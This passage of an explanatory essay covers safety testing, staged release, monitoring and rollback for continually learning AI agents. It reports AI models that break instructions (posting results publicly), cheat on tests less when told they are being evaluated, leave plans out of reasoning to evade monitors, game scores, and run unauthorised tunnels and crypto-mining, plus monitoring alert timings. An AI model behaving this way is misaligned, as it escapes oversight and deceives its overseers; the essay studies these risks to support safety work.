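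Thomas and colleagues also tried a t-test, which would pass the candidate on 200 records, and a bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much the average varies. Both need fewer records but can exceed the chosen error rate. In a simulation of a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strict bound found a safe improvement with 900 recorded attempts, while the bootstrap could do so with as few as 50. The tests wrongly passed fewer than 0.6 per cent of policies on this task, and none in a digital marketing task built on real data.

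The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to find one candidate and the rest to test it. Testing two candidates on the same records and releasing whichever passed could double the risk of error.

A live learner faces a similar problem because it repeats the test at every update. The original paper bounded the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds at 2δ, but Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05 and an update every two hours, the bound reaches 100 per cent after 40 hours. Keeping the total risk at 5 per cent for a year would require a δ of about one in 88,000 for each update. The strict bound would then need roughly three times as many records in each round.

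### Actions with no record

Importance weighting cannot show what happens after an action that the old policy never took. No record contains the action, which has the same effect on the estimate as giving it a reward of 0. Thomas and colleagues note that this makes the estimate too low. That errs on the side of caution if 0 is the worst possible result.

Suppose the baseline earns 0.60 and never deletes the last backup. A candidate deletes it in one episode in 10,000 and earns 0.62 in all the others. If the designer set the minimum score of 0 at the worst ordinary outage, a deletion is also recorded as 0, and the candidate's recorded average is just under 0.62. With enough records, the test would approve the candidate. But if losing the backup is really worth −1,000, the candidate's true average is about 0.52, which is worse than the baseline's.

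The designer could extend the scale to run from −1,000 to 1. The test would then reject the candidate, but a harmless improvement of 0.02 would be only about 0.00002 of the new range. The last term of the bound alone would require about 430,000 test episodes to confirm that improvement.

Actions that the old policy rarely took cause a milder version of the same problem. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020), which uses confidence bounds to decide when to deploy a new model, notes that estimates become very noisy when the old policy had only a small probability of choosing an action. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found that tests using plain importance sampling could not accept a policy too different from the old one. Tests using its own estimator, which combines importance weights with a learned model, accepted policies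 that differed more from the old one at about the same level of safety. However, the learned model can only extrapolate for an action that nobody has tried.

*Policy Certificates* (2018) points out that importance weights need records from a policy that chooses at random, whereas many efficient learners deploy policies that always choose the same action in a given state. If the server agent always restarts an overloaded service, its records contain no data on renting a machine instead. The test can therefore evaluate an action only after an earlier policy has tried it.

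The guarantee also concerns average reward in an environment that doesn't change. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies the same kind of test to a separate safety measure before each release. This prevents high reward from offsetting harm, but the records may still contain no examples of a rare disaster.

### Fixed tests

Fixed tests can cover situations that are missing from the records, but only if engineers think of them. For example, engineers can fill a disk during a backup in a copy of the data centre and see whether the candidate deletes anything.

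OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack, but also uploaded them to a public code repository. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When staff replayed a small set of the incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor.

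A test is less useful if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In tentative experiments for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same statement reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent.

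Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that this figure does not show whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. OpenAI found that over some reinforcement learning runs, its models came to reason more about how their work was graded and overseen.

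Repeating the same tests at every update makes this worse. Even if the training code never uses the test results, the release rule discards versions that fail, so a version that has learned to recognise the tests is more likely to be released than one that misbehaves during them. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some tests secret and regularly adding new ones.

### What clean traffic can prove

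Real traffic produces situations that nobody thought to test, but measuring rare disasters this way is slow. If each action independently has a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance of seeing none in n actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After n actions without a disaster, developers can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n.

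The table applies this rule to a system that takes 400 million actions a day and updates every two hours. Behdin and colleagues give that traffic figure for Cursor Tab, a code completion tool. The figure is only illustrative, since a bad code suggestion is rarely a disaster.

| Traffic without a disaster | Clean actions | Highest rate still plausible | Disasters a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
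| 1% for two hours | 333,000 | 9 in a million | 3,600 |
| All for two hours | 33 million | 9 in 100 million | 36 |
| All for one day | 400 million | 7.5 in a billion | 3 |
| All for three years | 438 billion | 7 in a trillion | One a year |

If a version lasts only two hours, developers can never show from its own traffic that it would cause fewer than 36 disasters a day. They could pool the records of many versions, but that would assume the updates had not changed the disaster rate, which is what they need to find out.

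Real actions are not independent either. If no disk filled up during a backup in those two hours, 33 million clean actions are almost no evidence of what the agent would do when one does.

### Releasing in stages

Since traffic cannot prove that a new version is safe, developers can limit how much harm it does while they are finding out:

expected harm = N × s × T × p × C

N is the number of actions per hour at full traffic, s is the share handled by the new version, and T is the number of hours until staff detect a problem and stop the release. The disaster rate per action is p, and C is the cost of each disaster.

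At 400 million actions a day, N is about 16.7 million actions an hour. Suppose the new version handles 1 per cent of traffic, detection takes six hours, the disaster rate is one in 10 million actions and each disaster costs $50,000. The expected number of disasters is then 0.1, and the expected cost is $5,000. With a full release, the expected cost would be $500,000. If the disaster is irreparable, the chance of at least one matters more than the expected cost, and that chance is about 9.5 per cent even with the 1 per cent release.

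Staging does little to limit harms that take a long time to appear. Suppose the disasters are detected only after 30 days, and the company extends the release to everyone after one day with no detected disasters. If later versions inherit the fault, about 1,160 disasters will have happened by day 30, compared with 1,200 if everyone had received the update immediately.

Small releases also slow on-policy learning. A version with 1 per cent of the traffic takes 100 times as long to collect a batch of records. Jackson and colleagues need large batches for Composer because the training signal is noisy. They also warn that training on records from older versions makes the learner more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

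Comparing the old and new versions side by side can mislead when they share resources. For example, if the new server agent deletes a file, the old one loses that file too. A switchback test alternates the whole system between versions, perhaps every hour. Lyft used such tests for driver matching, and Behdin and colleagues recommend that developers keep using them to validate a learner after release. Switching evenly means the new version runs half the time, so a small release should come first. A complaint may arrive a day later, when either version could be running, so staff need logs that record which version took each action.

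An automatic stopping rule can shorten T by halting the release without waiting for a person. But if the rule runs a check every five minutes and each check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a good version will set off about three false alarms a day. A stricter threshold for stopping produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect real problems.

When the harm would be irreparable, the rule has to react to early warning signs, such as a rise in blocked commands or attempts to change the backup schedule. It also needs a safe policy to switch to. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another source of warnings, a reasoning model that searches users' responses for signs of unknown failures.

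### Monitoring training runs

Developers also have to monitor training itself, since ROME opened its tunnel and mined cryptocurrency before any release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company expanded its monitoring after its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. For models at least as capable as Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, some of which it had not monitored before.

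Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. This monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Even when everyone meets these targets, an hour can pass before a pause, during which ten thousand copies of the server agent would make 600,000 decisions.

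Monitoring can also miss an incident for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model had internet access. Staff came across that set in August and found the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no further cases as severe.

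Penalties based on the monitor's alarms can teach an agent to evade the monitor, just as penalties from a blocker can. For example, the agent may leave its plan out of its written reasoning.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company says it is still working towards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use.

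### Restoring a checkpoint

When a release goes wrong, staff can restore an earlier checkpoint if they know which one is sound. If a fault takes 30 days to appear, restoring a checkpoint from before the fault discards a month of learning, including any useful adaptation to changes in the world.

Staff also have to remove the data the faulty version left behind. If its records remain in a replay buffer, or its notes in the agent's memory, the restored policy may relearn the same mistake.

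Restoring the model doesn't undo its actions. OpenAI's long-running model uploaded results as an entry in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

### Rules for systems that keep changing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a plan for future updates, called a predetermined change control plan, along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely effects. Once the agency has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

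The FDA announced a first final version of this guidance in December 2024 and issued the current one in August 2025. The guidance also explains which modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, medicine and critical infrastructure. These systems must undergo a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system's later inputs. These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission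 proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

Both sets of rules suit updates whose effects a company can describe beforehand, such as retraining a heart monitor on data from a new sensor. They are harder to apply to behaviour that a system discovers on its own. Cursor could have written a plan for improving Composer's edits, but the plan would probably not have mentioned that Composer might ask unnecessary questions to avoid a bad score.
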